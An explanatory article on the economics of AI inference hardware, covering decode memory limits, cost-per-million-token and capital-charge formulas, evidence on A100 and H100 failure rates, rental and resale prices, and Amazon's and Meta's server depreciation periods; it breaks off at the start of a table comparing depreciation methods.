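# GPU depreciation and the cost of AI inference, compared with wafer-scale and hardwired chips

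## What a token costs and how depreciation enters the sum

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but the same ability suits artificial intelligence, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. AI data centres now hold thousands of GPUs, most of them from Nvidia. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars and loses earning power within a few years, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years of its use and call this depreciation. Depreciation is one of the biggest costs for anyone who sells AI answers, and it depends on how many years the chip will stay profitable to run, which no buyer knows in advance.

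Several companies now sell chips that do little except produce AI answers. Cerebras makes a wafer-scale chip, a single processor that takes up nearly a whole silicon wafer. Taalas makes hardwired chips, which have one model built into their circuits. Whether either chip can undercut a GPU depends on its cost per answer, which is calculated the same way as a GPU's.

### Prefill, decode and the wait for memory

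Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers usually charge per million tokens. The model is a long list of numbers called weights, which training sets and inference doesn't change. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta gives away, has eight billion weights.

A chip generates an answer in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy because the chip fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to every token of the prompt. In decode, the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes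 per calculation as prefill for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, compares the time a chip needs to read the weights with the time it needs for the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so in the simplest case a decode step lasts as long as the slower of the two:

> time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

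N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the memory bandwidth, or the bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of calculations it can do per second. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip serves at the same time. Each token requires two calculations per weight, a multiplication and an addition.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025). At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B fills 16 gigabytes. For each token, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would gain nothing. A lone user gets at most 209 tokens a second. At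 that rate, and at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, a million tokens cost $2.65.

Serving more users at once lowers the cost per token. The chip applies each weight it fetches to every user's conversation, and adding users doesn't lengthen the step until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. That happens at b = p × C ÷ 2B, or 295 users, when the cost per million tokens would be just under one cent.

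An H100 can't hold 295 long conversations at once, because each one takes up memory. The model keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and reads it for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of this cache in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about one gigabyte. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 60 conversations of that length once the weights are loaded.

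The chip must also read each user's cache separately, whereas one read of the weights serves all users. With 60 conversations running, it reads 79 gigabytes per step instead of 16, and the step takes 24 milliseconds. Its throughput for all users together is then about 2,500 tokens per second, while the speed per user has dropped from 209 tokens per second to 42. A million tokens cost $0.22, which is a twelfth of the price with a single user but more than twenty times the ideal. Real software will have lower throughput than this, and so a higher cost per token.

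Decode therefore needs memory that is both fast and large, which is hard to buy. GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of dense memory beside the processor. SRAM, which sits on the processor itself, is much faster but much more expensive per bit, and the H100's main SRAM cache holds only 50 megabytes. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory nearly halved between 2022 and 2025.

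Cerebras uses SRAM as its main memory. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) write in *Cerebras* that this gives more bandwidth and faster tokens but less capacity, and so less total throughput per dollar. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, a maker of rival chips, are more sceptical. They write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM of Cerebras and of Groq, another chip company, and that both had to add external memory. Operators can also run prefill and decode, or parts of decode, on different kinds of chip, which engineers call disaggregated inference.

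### How many years a GPU has

A chip's "life" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about AI hardware comes from mixing them up. Physical life is the time until the chip fails. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), a CNN report, cites an estimate of five to ten years. It also cites data scientist David Bader, who puts GPU failures at about 9% a year. At that rate, a fleet would still have 75% of its GPUs working after three years and 57% after six if owners repaired and replaced nothing.

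Economic life is the number of years in which the chip earns more than it costs to keep running. It can end while the chip still works. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to data-centre GPUs and finds that the price of a given amount of 16-bit arithmetic falls by 30% a year, or by half roughly every two years, so an old GPU competes with newer ones that provide the same arithmetic for less money. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that owners can move an old GPU to lighter work, which lengthens its economic life.

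Book life, which accountants call "useful life", is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of the chip in its accounts. Companies usually use straight-line depreciation, which subtracts the residual value (what the owner can sell the chip for at the end) from the cost and charges an equal share of the rest each year. *Depreciation and Amortisation of Property, Plant and Equipment and Intangible Assets* explains that depreciation under the international accounting rules is meant to allocate a cost, not to track what the machine is worth. ACT Wiki's *Economic life*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, adds that book life may be shorter than economic life, because the owner may plan to sell the asset while it is still useful to somebody else.

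Critics of the AI industry worry about the opposite case. Kshirsagar argues in *AI Chip Lifespans* that old chips do find buyers, but at prices too low to justify book lives of five or six years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 Nvidia's V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4% of its launch price and sold second-hand for $60. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2% and sold for $1,900. But an owner with steady work for an A100 may get more out of keeping it than selling it.

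A GPU's book life affects the profit a company reports each year, but not the cost of producing a token. For a $40,000 GPU with no residual value, the yearly depreciation charge is $13,333 over three years and $6,667 over six. The cost of a token depends on the GPU's economic life, or the time until the owner sells it.

### From the price of a GPU to the price of a token

The last step in calculating the cost per million tokens, according to Nvidia's company blog, is to divide a GPU's hourly cost by the number of tokens it produces in that hour and multiply by a million. The hourly cost includes depreciation.

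The simplest way to get an hourly cost is to divide the chip's price by the hours in its life. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. It spreads the price of 120,000 yuan over three years of 8,760 hours each, which gives $0.64 an hour, and adds $0.08 for electricity and $0.06 for maintenance. This leaves out the return that lenders or shareholders expect on the money they put into the GPU.

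A mortgage formula puts the return in. Suppose the owner borrows the price P at a yearly rate r, the cost of capital, and repays it in n equal instalments at the end of each year. An instalment A that falls due in t years is worth A ÷ (1 + r)^t today, and all n of them together must be worth P. Adding up the series gives P = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r. Turned round, this is

> yearly capital charge = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

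The charge covers both depreciation and the return on capital. If the owner expects to sell the chip for S at the end, P falls by S ÷ (1 + r)^n. If the chip is specialised and sells in small numbers, P has to include a share of the one-time cost of design and masks.

The cost of a paid hour is the yearly charge divided by the paid hours in a year, plus the hourly running cost, which is mostly power and data-centre space. Paid hours are 8,760 times the utilisation, the share of available hours in which the chip does paid work. Dividing the cost of a paid hour by the millions of tokens the chip produces in an hour gives the cost per million tokens.

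In an illustrative case, a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and the cost of capital is 10%. The GPU does paid work for 6,132 hours a year, a utilisation of 70%. It costs $0.40 an hour to run and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour.

If the GPU lasts three years, the yearly capital charge is $16,085. (Interest raises the debt to $44,000 in the first year, and the instalment reduces it to $27,915. The debt is $14,622 after the second instalment and zero after the third.) The capital charge is $2.62 per paid hour. Adding the running cost brings the total to $3.02 an hour, or $0.84 per million tokens.

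With a six-year life, the yearly charge is $9,184, the GPU costs $1.90 an hour, and a million tokens cost $0.53. Doubling the life cuts the cost per token by 37% rather than 50%, because interest runs for longer and the running cost stays the same. If the GPU kept 15.8% of its price after six years, as the A100 roughly did, resale would lower the cost of a million tokens only to $0.49.

Two published sources give figures to compare with these inputs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full capital cost for a very large cloud company at $250,000 for a server with eight H100s and $3.9 million for a rack with 72 of the newer GB200s. That is about $31,000 and $54,000 per GPU, so the $40,000 assumed here falls between them. For running costs, the older *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) lists hosting costs of $1,871 a month for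 an eight-GPU H100 server, compared with capital costs of $7,025. Hosting therefore costs $0.32 per GPU for every hour of the month, or $0.46 for every paid hour at 70% utilisation.

Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose estimates are widely used on this subject. *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost of ownership in July 2026 at $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. Using the firm's capital costs, the formula gives $1.22 and $1.82 with a six-year life, a 10% cost of capital, running costs of $0.40 an hour and every hour of the year counted. The match is partly luck, since the GB200 draws far more power than the H100 and cannot cost the same to run. A five-year life at 5% would fit just as well, but a three-year life gives too high a cost for the H100, $1.59 even with no interest. Hourly costs this low therefore seem to be based on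 a fairly long life.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* is more optimistic, stating that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed the initial outlay after only a few quarters. If so, the length of a GPU's life would hardly matter. The GPU in the example would need to bring in $6.52 per paid hour to recover its price within a year, not counting running costs. That is more than twice its full hourly cost over a three-year life.

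### When utilisation and throughput matter as much as life

The table shows how the cost per million tokens for the same $40,000 GPU varies with its life, utilisation and throughput. Utilisation is 70% and throughput is 1,000 tokens a second unless a column heading gives another value.

| Life | Base case | 40% utilisation | 90% utilisation | 500 tokens a second | 2,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
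| 1 year | $2.10 | $3.60 | $1.66 | $4.21 | $1.05 |
| 2 years | $1.16 | $1.94 | $0.92 | $2.31 | $0.58 |
| 3 years | $0.84 | $1.39 | $0.68 | $1.68 | $0.42 |
| 4 years | $0.68 | $1.11 | $0.56 | $1.37 | $0.34 |
| 6 years | $0.53 | $0.84 | $0.43 | $1.05 | $0.26 |

A GPU that lasts six years but is used for paid work only 40% of the time produces tokens at $0.84 per million, the same as the three-year GPU at 70%, so the owner gains nothing from the longer life if utilization falls that far. In practice the owner does slightly worse, because the rack space still costs money while the GPU is idle and the example counts running costs only in paid hours.

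Throughput affects the cost per token even more, because it divides the whole hourly cost, including electricity. The three-year GPU would need to produce 59% more tokens a second to match the saving from doubling its life. Throughput often differs by much more than that between real installations. A utilisation figure based on paid hours does not capture all of this difference, because a customer may rent a GPU around the clock and send it hardly any requests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that an H100 running Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B at one request a second costs $15.25 per million tokens, which is more than buying them from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which spreads the cost of an eight-GPU system over five years, likewise warns that its figures hold only when there is enough work to fill the machine.

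*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports the widest gap in token cost between small and large GPU installations. It prices DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, on a $350,000 server with eight H100s, written off over two years. The server handles about sixteen users at a comfortable speed, and a million tokens cost $21. On a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users, at the same hourly cost per GPU, a million tokens cost $0.26. Keeping the small server for six years instead of two would cut its cost to about $8 per million tokens, still about thirty times the cluster's. The paper argues for a rival chip aimed at small installations, so Yuan and Long have a reason to make the small GPU server look expensive. But the server's cost would fall to $9.41 over the two-year write-off only if it served a hundred users at 6 tokens a second each, which is slower than most people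 read.

Yuan and Long say a longer write-off would lower all their costs roughly in proportion and leave the comparisons unchanged. This holds if the machines last equally long. A chip with a useful life of one year costs $2.10 per million tokens in the table, and it would have to produce two and a half times as many tokens for its price as the three-year GPU to match the GPU's cost per token.

The formula also applies the same charge every year, as if the last year of a GPU's life were worth as much as the first. If its hourly earnings instead fell by 30% a year, in step with the price of new computing power, the GPU in the example would still cover its running cost in the sixth year. But to recover its price with a 10% return over those six years, it would have to earn $3.54 an hour in the first year. That is more than the $3.02 an hour it would need to earn over a three-year life with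 steady earnings.

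## Nvidia's A100 and H100: how long they run and what they earn

The A100, from 2020, and the H100, from 2022, have been in use long enough to show how well GPUs hold up and how their earnings change as newer chips arrive. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects much of the evidence and concludes that the chips keep working while their rental income falls. The studies behind Zeoli's figures mostly support this conclusion, though some cover less than he suggests.

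### Job crashes and dead GPUs

The most quoted GPU failure figure comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of those, and errors in the GPUs' HBM caused another 72. At that rate, 100 GPUs would have about nine such faults a year, which many people repeat as a 9% annual failure rate. David Bader gave CNN the same figure, which may come from the same run.

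As Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not replaced GPUs. In a training run like this one, all the GPUs work in step on one model, so a single memory error can stop the whole job. The GPU usually remains usable. An A100 or H100 has 512 spare rows of memory, and at its next reset it swaps one in for the faulty row. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training quickly, separates faults after which the job can resume on the same GPUs from "fatal" ones that require a reset, a repair or a new part. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. A fault disrupts inference less than training because it stops only the GPUs that run one copy of the model.

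Few operators publish how many GPUs they replace. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. These counts are very small, and the true rate for the H100 could be as high as 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were also less heavily used than many, with an average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

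Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a much larger fleet, the 27,756 V100s in its Summit supercomputer. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) counts the fleet's double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same word of memory and the GPU can detect the damage but not correct it. Only 112 of the GPUs, or 0.4%, had one between January 2020 and May 2022, a shorter period than the five and a half years Zeoli gives. The data leave out failures that don't show up as memory errors. The monthly number of double-bit errors stayed about level, which suggests that the memory wasn't wearing out, but GPUs that had worked harder over the long run were more prone to these errors.

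The most direct evidence on inference comes from *DumpsterCluster*, which describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that served a language model for a year. A restart fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. Eight parts failed: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. Stress tests had already removed the weakest GPUs before the cluster went into service.

| GPUs | Period | Event counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
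|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s, Meta | 54 days | Job interruptions due to a GPU or its HBM | 9.1 |
| 448 A100s, Delta | 895 days | GPUs replaced | 0.36 |
| 608 H100s, Delta | 146 days | GPUs replaced | 0.82 |
| 27,756 V100s, Summit | 28 months | GPUs with at least one double-bit error | 0.17 |
| 128 used V100s, *DumpsterCluster* | 1 year | Dead GPUs | 0.8 |

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM, which had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters and often needed the vendor to make the repair. That rate covers hardware in general, and only one of the eight failed parts in *DumpsterCluster* was a GPU. Even so, it is far higher than any rate at Delta.

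Age may matter too. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at a survival study of Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge ran from 2012 to 2019. It considers only the GPUs in the bottom third of each cabinet, where the cooling air came in. More than 95% of them were still working after three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions but only a little over 60% in the worst. GPUs in the worst positions must therefore have failed at up to 14% a year in years four to six, many times the rate at Delta, which Cui and colleagues watched for less than three years.

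Memory is the H100's weak point. At Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of running, against once every 32 years for an A100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s' larger memory, which was 96 gigabytes of HBM against the A100s' 40. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that HBM has become the largest single cause of interruptions, at 23%, while faults in the GPUs' arithmetic have dropped to 7%. Their newer run, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs to a server.

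These faults add little to the cost of a token. Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99% of the time, even though a bad error could take a server offline for most of a day. Owners lose far more paid hours to a lack of customers than to faults. Most A100s will probably last six years in a well-cooled building. Most H100s probably will too, but the oldest are only about four years old.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

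A much shorter lifespan, of one to three years, still appears in the press and comes from one anonymous remark. In October 2024 an investor who posts as Tech Fund shared a screenshot in which a "GenAI principal architect" at Google guesses that a heavily used GPU lasts "three years at most". Tom's Hardware reported the remark and noted that it could not verify the architect's name. Goedecke thinks the screenshot came from Tegus, a service that pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, which gives them a reason to sound confident. He also asks why someone who knew Google's actual failure rate wouldn't have given it. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated the remark in August 2026.

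Operators who speak on the record report much longer chip lives. In October 2025 the head of infrastructure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs (AI chips that Google designs for itself) were running at full utilisation. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, now puts a GPU's life at eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

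None of these speakers is neutral, since Nvidia sells GPUs and the other two companies have spent heavily on AI chips. Google's statement also omits how many TPUs of that age have failed. But the speakers are describing whole fleets and have the data, so their claims deserve more weight than an anonymous guess.

The dates when cloud companies retired old GPUs also suggest long lives. Microsoft's Azure scheduled its K80, P100 and P40 machines for retirement in August and September 2023. Nvidia had launched those chips between 2014 and 2016, so Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* gives them a service life of seven to nine years. Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after seven and a half to eight years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026. Zeoli counts this as nine years, but the chip's 2016 release makes it closer to ten.

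A retirement date doesn't show how many of the machines were still working or whether they were still making money. Operators can also retire machines for reasons other than wear. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation in the new version of CUDA, its software for running calculations on GPUs. Oak Ridge shut Titan down while it still worked because newer hardware was a better use of money and maintenance.

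A better argument for short lives, made by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, is that newer hardware quickly makes the equipment in AI data centres obsolete (Tully, 2026). If he is right, rental prices for old GPUs should fall quickly.

### What an hour on an H100 or A100 costs

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The table shows prices since then, mostly from figures Zeoli collects. A spot price is the price of immediate use with no long commitment.

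| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | Rental price during the shortage |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot, SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot, SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud price, Ornn |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions |
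| October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

The rows mix different kinds of prices. A one-year contract normally costs less per hour than a short rental, so the drop from $8 to $1.70 overstates the fall. Advertised prices are also higher than the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a gap of 79 cents between the two in the same week. The H100's spot price fell about 22% a year between mid-2024 and September 2026. Measured from the $8 price of 2023, the fall is 30% a year, but that price came from a severe shortage.

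Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and six years later the price is between $1.02 and $1.58. That is a fall of 15% to 21% a year, and Zeoli puts it at 18%. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data-centre space, so the GPU still brings in at least two and a half times what it costs to run. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs and borrows heavily to buy them, signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the model will be nine years old.

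Brightman is therefore right that GPUs lose value quickly, but a GPU that still rents for a third of its original price after six years is far from worthless.

### Why old GPUs became dearer in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 38% in the five months after its October 2025 low. GPUs available for immediate rent sold out, and CoreWeave reported that prices rose in the same quarter for A100s, H100s and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Later in the year, the price of renting an H100 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, rose 22% in a month, as 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

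The main cause seems to be a shortage of newer chips. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's two latest generations of GPUs, Blackwell and Rubin, turned to the H100. Customers compare GPUs by the price of a given amount of computing, so when the newest GPU gets more expensive, owners of older ones can charge more too. On Ornn in September, the H100 cost 72% as much as an H200 and 49% as much as a B200, a Blackwell GPU. By late November the B200 had risen to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the H100's price had risen again that week.

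Another reason, which HardverFokusz.hu attributes to the investor Gavin Baker, is that AI models are becoming more efficient, so an old chip can do more useful work in an hour. That effect could outlast the shortage. But efficient models also run on new GPUs, so they raise the value of an old one only while demand for AI grows fast enough to keep both in use. If Nvidia catches up with its orders, the H100's rental price will probably start falling again.

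### What a used GPU sells for

Resale prices have been even less steady than rents. A new H100 cost between $25,000 and $40,000 from mid-2024 to early 2026, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Used ones sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when buyers couldn't get new ones fast enough, and then the price dropped sharply. In October 2026 the data firm Silicon Data reported that the newer B200 was also reselling above its original price, at 158%, and that A100s and H100s were holding their value better than expected.

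That is hard to reconcile with the $1,900 that a used A100 sold for in March 2026. At current rental rates, an A100 that does paid work 70% of the time earns between $3,800 and $7,200 a year after running costs. A buyer who paid $1,900 would recover the price within about six months.

Timing may be part of the answer, since the market tightened after March. But a bare GPU also can't earn anything until its buyer has a server, a fast network, data-centre space and customers, and it may come without a warranty. IntuitionLabs, which surveyed used prices in September 2026, advises buyers to consider the warranty and the GPU's running history as well as the price, and cautions that asking prices don't represent the whole market. For a company that already has its A100s installed and rented out, the resale price is therefore only the minimum they are worth, and it matters most if the customers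 leave.

Some of the gap may be avoidable. Linda Li of Re-Teck argues that operators should plan a chip's next use before they first install it (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck recovers old hardware and would profit from such planning.

### What an H100 bought in 2023 has earned

Zeoli calculates the income from an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, which includes its share of the server, network and storage. As in the earlier example, he uses a utilisation of 70% and a running cost of $0.40 an hour. He uses the spot prices of the time for the first three years and assumes that the rent stays at $2.35 an hour for the next three.

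| Year | Average rent per hour | Earnings after running costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.70 | $32,500 | $32,500 |
| 2 | $3.30 | $17,800 | $50,300 |
| 3 | $2.80 | $14,700 | $65,000 |
| 4 (assumed) | $2.35 | $12,000 | $77,000 |
| 5 (assumed) | $2.35 | $12,000 | $89,000 |
| 6 (assumed) | $2.35 | $12,000 | $101,000 |

Half of the six-year total arrives in the first two years. Suppose the buyer borrowed the whole $40,000 at 10%. Interest raises the debt to $44,000 in the first year and the earnings cut it to $11,500. The second year's earnings pay off the rest with $5,150 to spare. Everything after that is profit, so for this buyer it hardly matters whether the GPU lasts four years or eight. (In the company's accounts, straight-line depreciation makes the early years look cheap and the late ones expensive.)

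Few owners did quite this well. The calculation assumes that the GPU was running while rents were near their peak and that the owner always got the spot price. Many owners rent out GPUs on long contracts, which pay less per hour but may keep them rented for more hours.

The date of purchase makes a large difference. A buyer who paid the same $40,000 a year later, in the second half of 2024, missed the year in which a GPU earned $32,500. On the same assumptions, that buyer still owes $14,120 after two years and doesn't clear the debt until the fourth. At October 2025's rent of $1.70 an hour, a GPU with 70% utilisation earns only about $7,970 a year after running costs. Paying off $40,000 at 10% over six years takes $9,184 a year, so an owner would have lost money at that rent even if it had never fallen further.

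### How much a GPU must earn at first if rents fall

The mortgage formula for the yearly capital charge changes when a GPU's earnings shrink from year to year. Let R be what the GPU earns in its first year after running costs, and let this net rent fall by a share g each year. In year t it is R × (1 − g)^(t − 1). Discounted at the cost of capital r, as in the mortgage formula, the earnings over n years must add up to the price P:

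> P = R ÷ (1 + r) × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n − 1)), where q = (1 − g) ÷ (1 + r)

The series in brackets adds up to (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q), and 1 − q equals (r + g) ÷ (1 + r). The factors of 1 + r cancel, which leaves

> R = P × (r + g) ÷ (1 − ((1 − g) ÷ (1 + r))^n)

When g is zero, this is the mortgage formula again. For a $40,000 GPU with a 10% cost of capital, a six-year life and net rents that fall by 20% a year, q is 0.727 and q^6 is 0.148. The GPU then has to earn $12,000 ÷ 0.852, or about $14,080, in its first year, and its rent falls to about $4,600 by the sixth. With level rents, it would have to earn about $9,180 a year.

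The next table gives the first-year net rent for other lives and rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in net rent | 3-year life | 6-year life | 9-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16,090 | $9,180 | $6,950 |
| 10% | $17,690 | $11,430 | $9,570 |
| 20% | $19,500 | $14,080 | $12,720 |
| 30% | $21,560 | $17,140 | $16,280 |
| 40% | $23,870 | $20,540 | $20,090 |

A long life is worth less the faster rents fall. If rents stay level, the owner of a GPU that lasts nine years instead of six can charge 24% less in the first year. If rents fall by 20% a year, the three extra years allow a cut of only 10%, and if they fall by 30% a year, only 5%. A buyer who expects rents to fall that fast has little reason to care whether the GPU can last nine years. Buyers in 2023 did well even though rents then fell steeply, because first-year earnings, $32,500 in Zeoli's example, were higher than any figure in the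 table.

The formula slightly overstates what the owner earns, because it applies the yearly fall to the rent after running costs. The customer's price falls, but power and data-centre space cost about the same each year. Suppose the hourly price of an H100 falls by 18% a year, as the A100's has, and running costs stay at $0.40 an hour. To pay back $40,000 with a 10% return over six years, the GPU has to rent for $2.79 an hour in its first year. In its sixth year it would rent for $1.04, close to the bottom of the range for a six-year-old A100 today.

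The transaction price in mid-October 2026 was $2.74. Somebody who bought an H100 for $40,000 then could expect roughly to break even, after allowing for the 10% return, if the shortage faded slowly. If the rent instead dropped straight back to $1.70 and then fell by 18% a year, the owner would recover only about half of the purchase price.

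## Amazon and Meta: two opposite estimates of server life

When Amazon or Meta installs a GPU server, it has to choose how many years to depreciate it over before anyone knows how rental prices will change. Both companies own so much equipment that changing this period by one year can change reported profit by billions of dollars.

Amazon spread the cost of a server over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, explains that processors were improving more slowly and that Amazon had enough different customers to keep older machines in use. *Tech Giants Extending Server Depreciation Period* (Zhu, 2025) notes that Microsoft and Google also lengthened their depreciation periods. All three eventually reached six years for servers.

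Amazon reached that estimate in two more steps, and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* traces them through the company's filings. Amazon attributed the 2022 change to better hardware, software and data-centre design, and didn't mention AI.

| From | Company and equipment | Old book life | New book life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
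| January 2022 | Amazon, servers | 4 years | 5 years | $3.6 billion less (includes networking equipment, which went from 5 years to 6) |
| January 2024 | Amazon, servers | 5 years | 6 years | $3.2 billion less |
| January 2025 | Amazon, some servers and networking equipment | 6 years | 5 years | $1.4 billion more |
| January 2025 | Meta, most servers and network equipment | 4 to 5 years | 5.5 years | $2.9 billion less |

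Amazon went back to a five-year estimate for part of its fleet in 2025. Its *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, a note to its accounts for 2024, attributes the change to "an increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. Amazon also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early for the same reason. These early retirements cost $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, and Amazon expected them to cost another $600 million in 2025. The note doesn't identify the machines, but they probably weren't recent GPUs, since Amazon still hadn't retired any A100 servers by February 2026.

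At the same time, Amazon lengthened the depreciation period for heavy equipment, which supports its warehouses and data centres, from ten years to 13. It expected this to add $900 million to operating income in 2025, more than the $700 million it expected to lose from the shorter server lives.

The shorter lives added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The forecast had covered only equipment already installed, so the other $700 million or so came from new purchases. Depreciating a new server over five years instead of six adds a thirtieth of its price to annual depreciation. If Amazon bought evenly through the year, it must have put about $42 billion of new equipment on the five-year life. Amazon reported that the original cost of all its servers and networking equipment rose by $59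 billion that year, from $113 billion to $172 billion. Much of what it buys now therefore seems to have the shorter life.

Meta (2025) announced its own change in a footnote to its results. It said it had assessed the lives of certain servers and network assets but did not say what it had found. The change added $2.59 billion to net income in 2025, or $1 a share, according to Hudson Labs. That figure covers only equipment in service at the end of 2024, so the full benefit was larger.

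Amazon lowered its estimate of server life, while Meta raised its own from a lower starting point, so the two are now close. Amazon (2026) lists five to six years for servers and networking equipment, and Meta uses five and a half. Amazon may also have a business reason to be more cautious about AI servers, because its cloud customers can leave for a rival with newer chips, whereas Meta uses its chips itself.

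Neither company appears to have changed its estimate again in 2026. Hudson Labs' list of recent changes, which isn't exhaustive, includes nothing new from either. Of the seven companies on the list, only Amazon shortened a book life. DigitalOcean and Fastly, two smaller cloud companies, both lengthened theirs from five years to six.

### What a longer book life does to reported profit

If a company spends $100 billion on servers with no residual value, annual straight-line depreciation is $16.7 billion over six years or $25 billion over four. Compared with the four-year schedule, the six-year schedule raises pre-tax profit by $8.3 billion in each of the first four years. It then lowers profit by $16.7 billion in each of the fifth and sixth years, when the four-year schedule would have no depreciation left.

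The $40,000 GPU in the earlier examples produces about 22 billion tokens a year. Its depreciation is 45 cents per million tokens with a four-year book life and 30 cents with a six-year life, but the cash cost of a token is the same.

A company can also keep the six-year life and charge more of the cost in the early years. One common way is to add the numbers one through six, which gives 21, and charge 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on. The table compares the methods for the $100 billion purchase, in billions of dollars.

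| Year | Straight-line, 6 years | Straight-line, 4 years | Front-loaded, 6 years |
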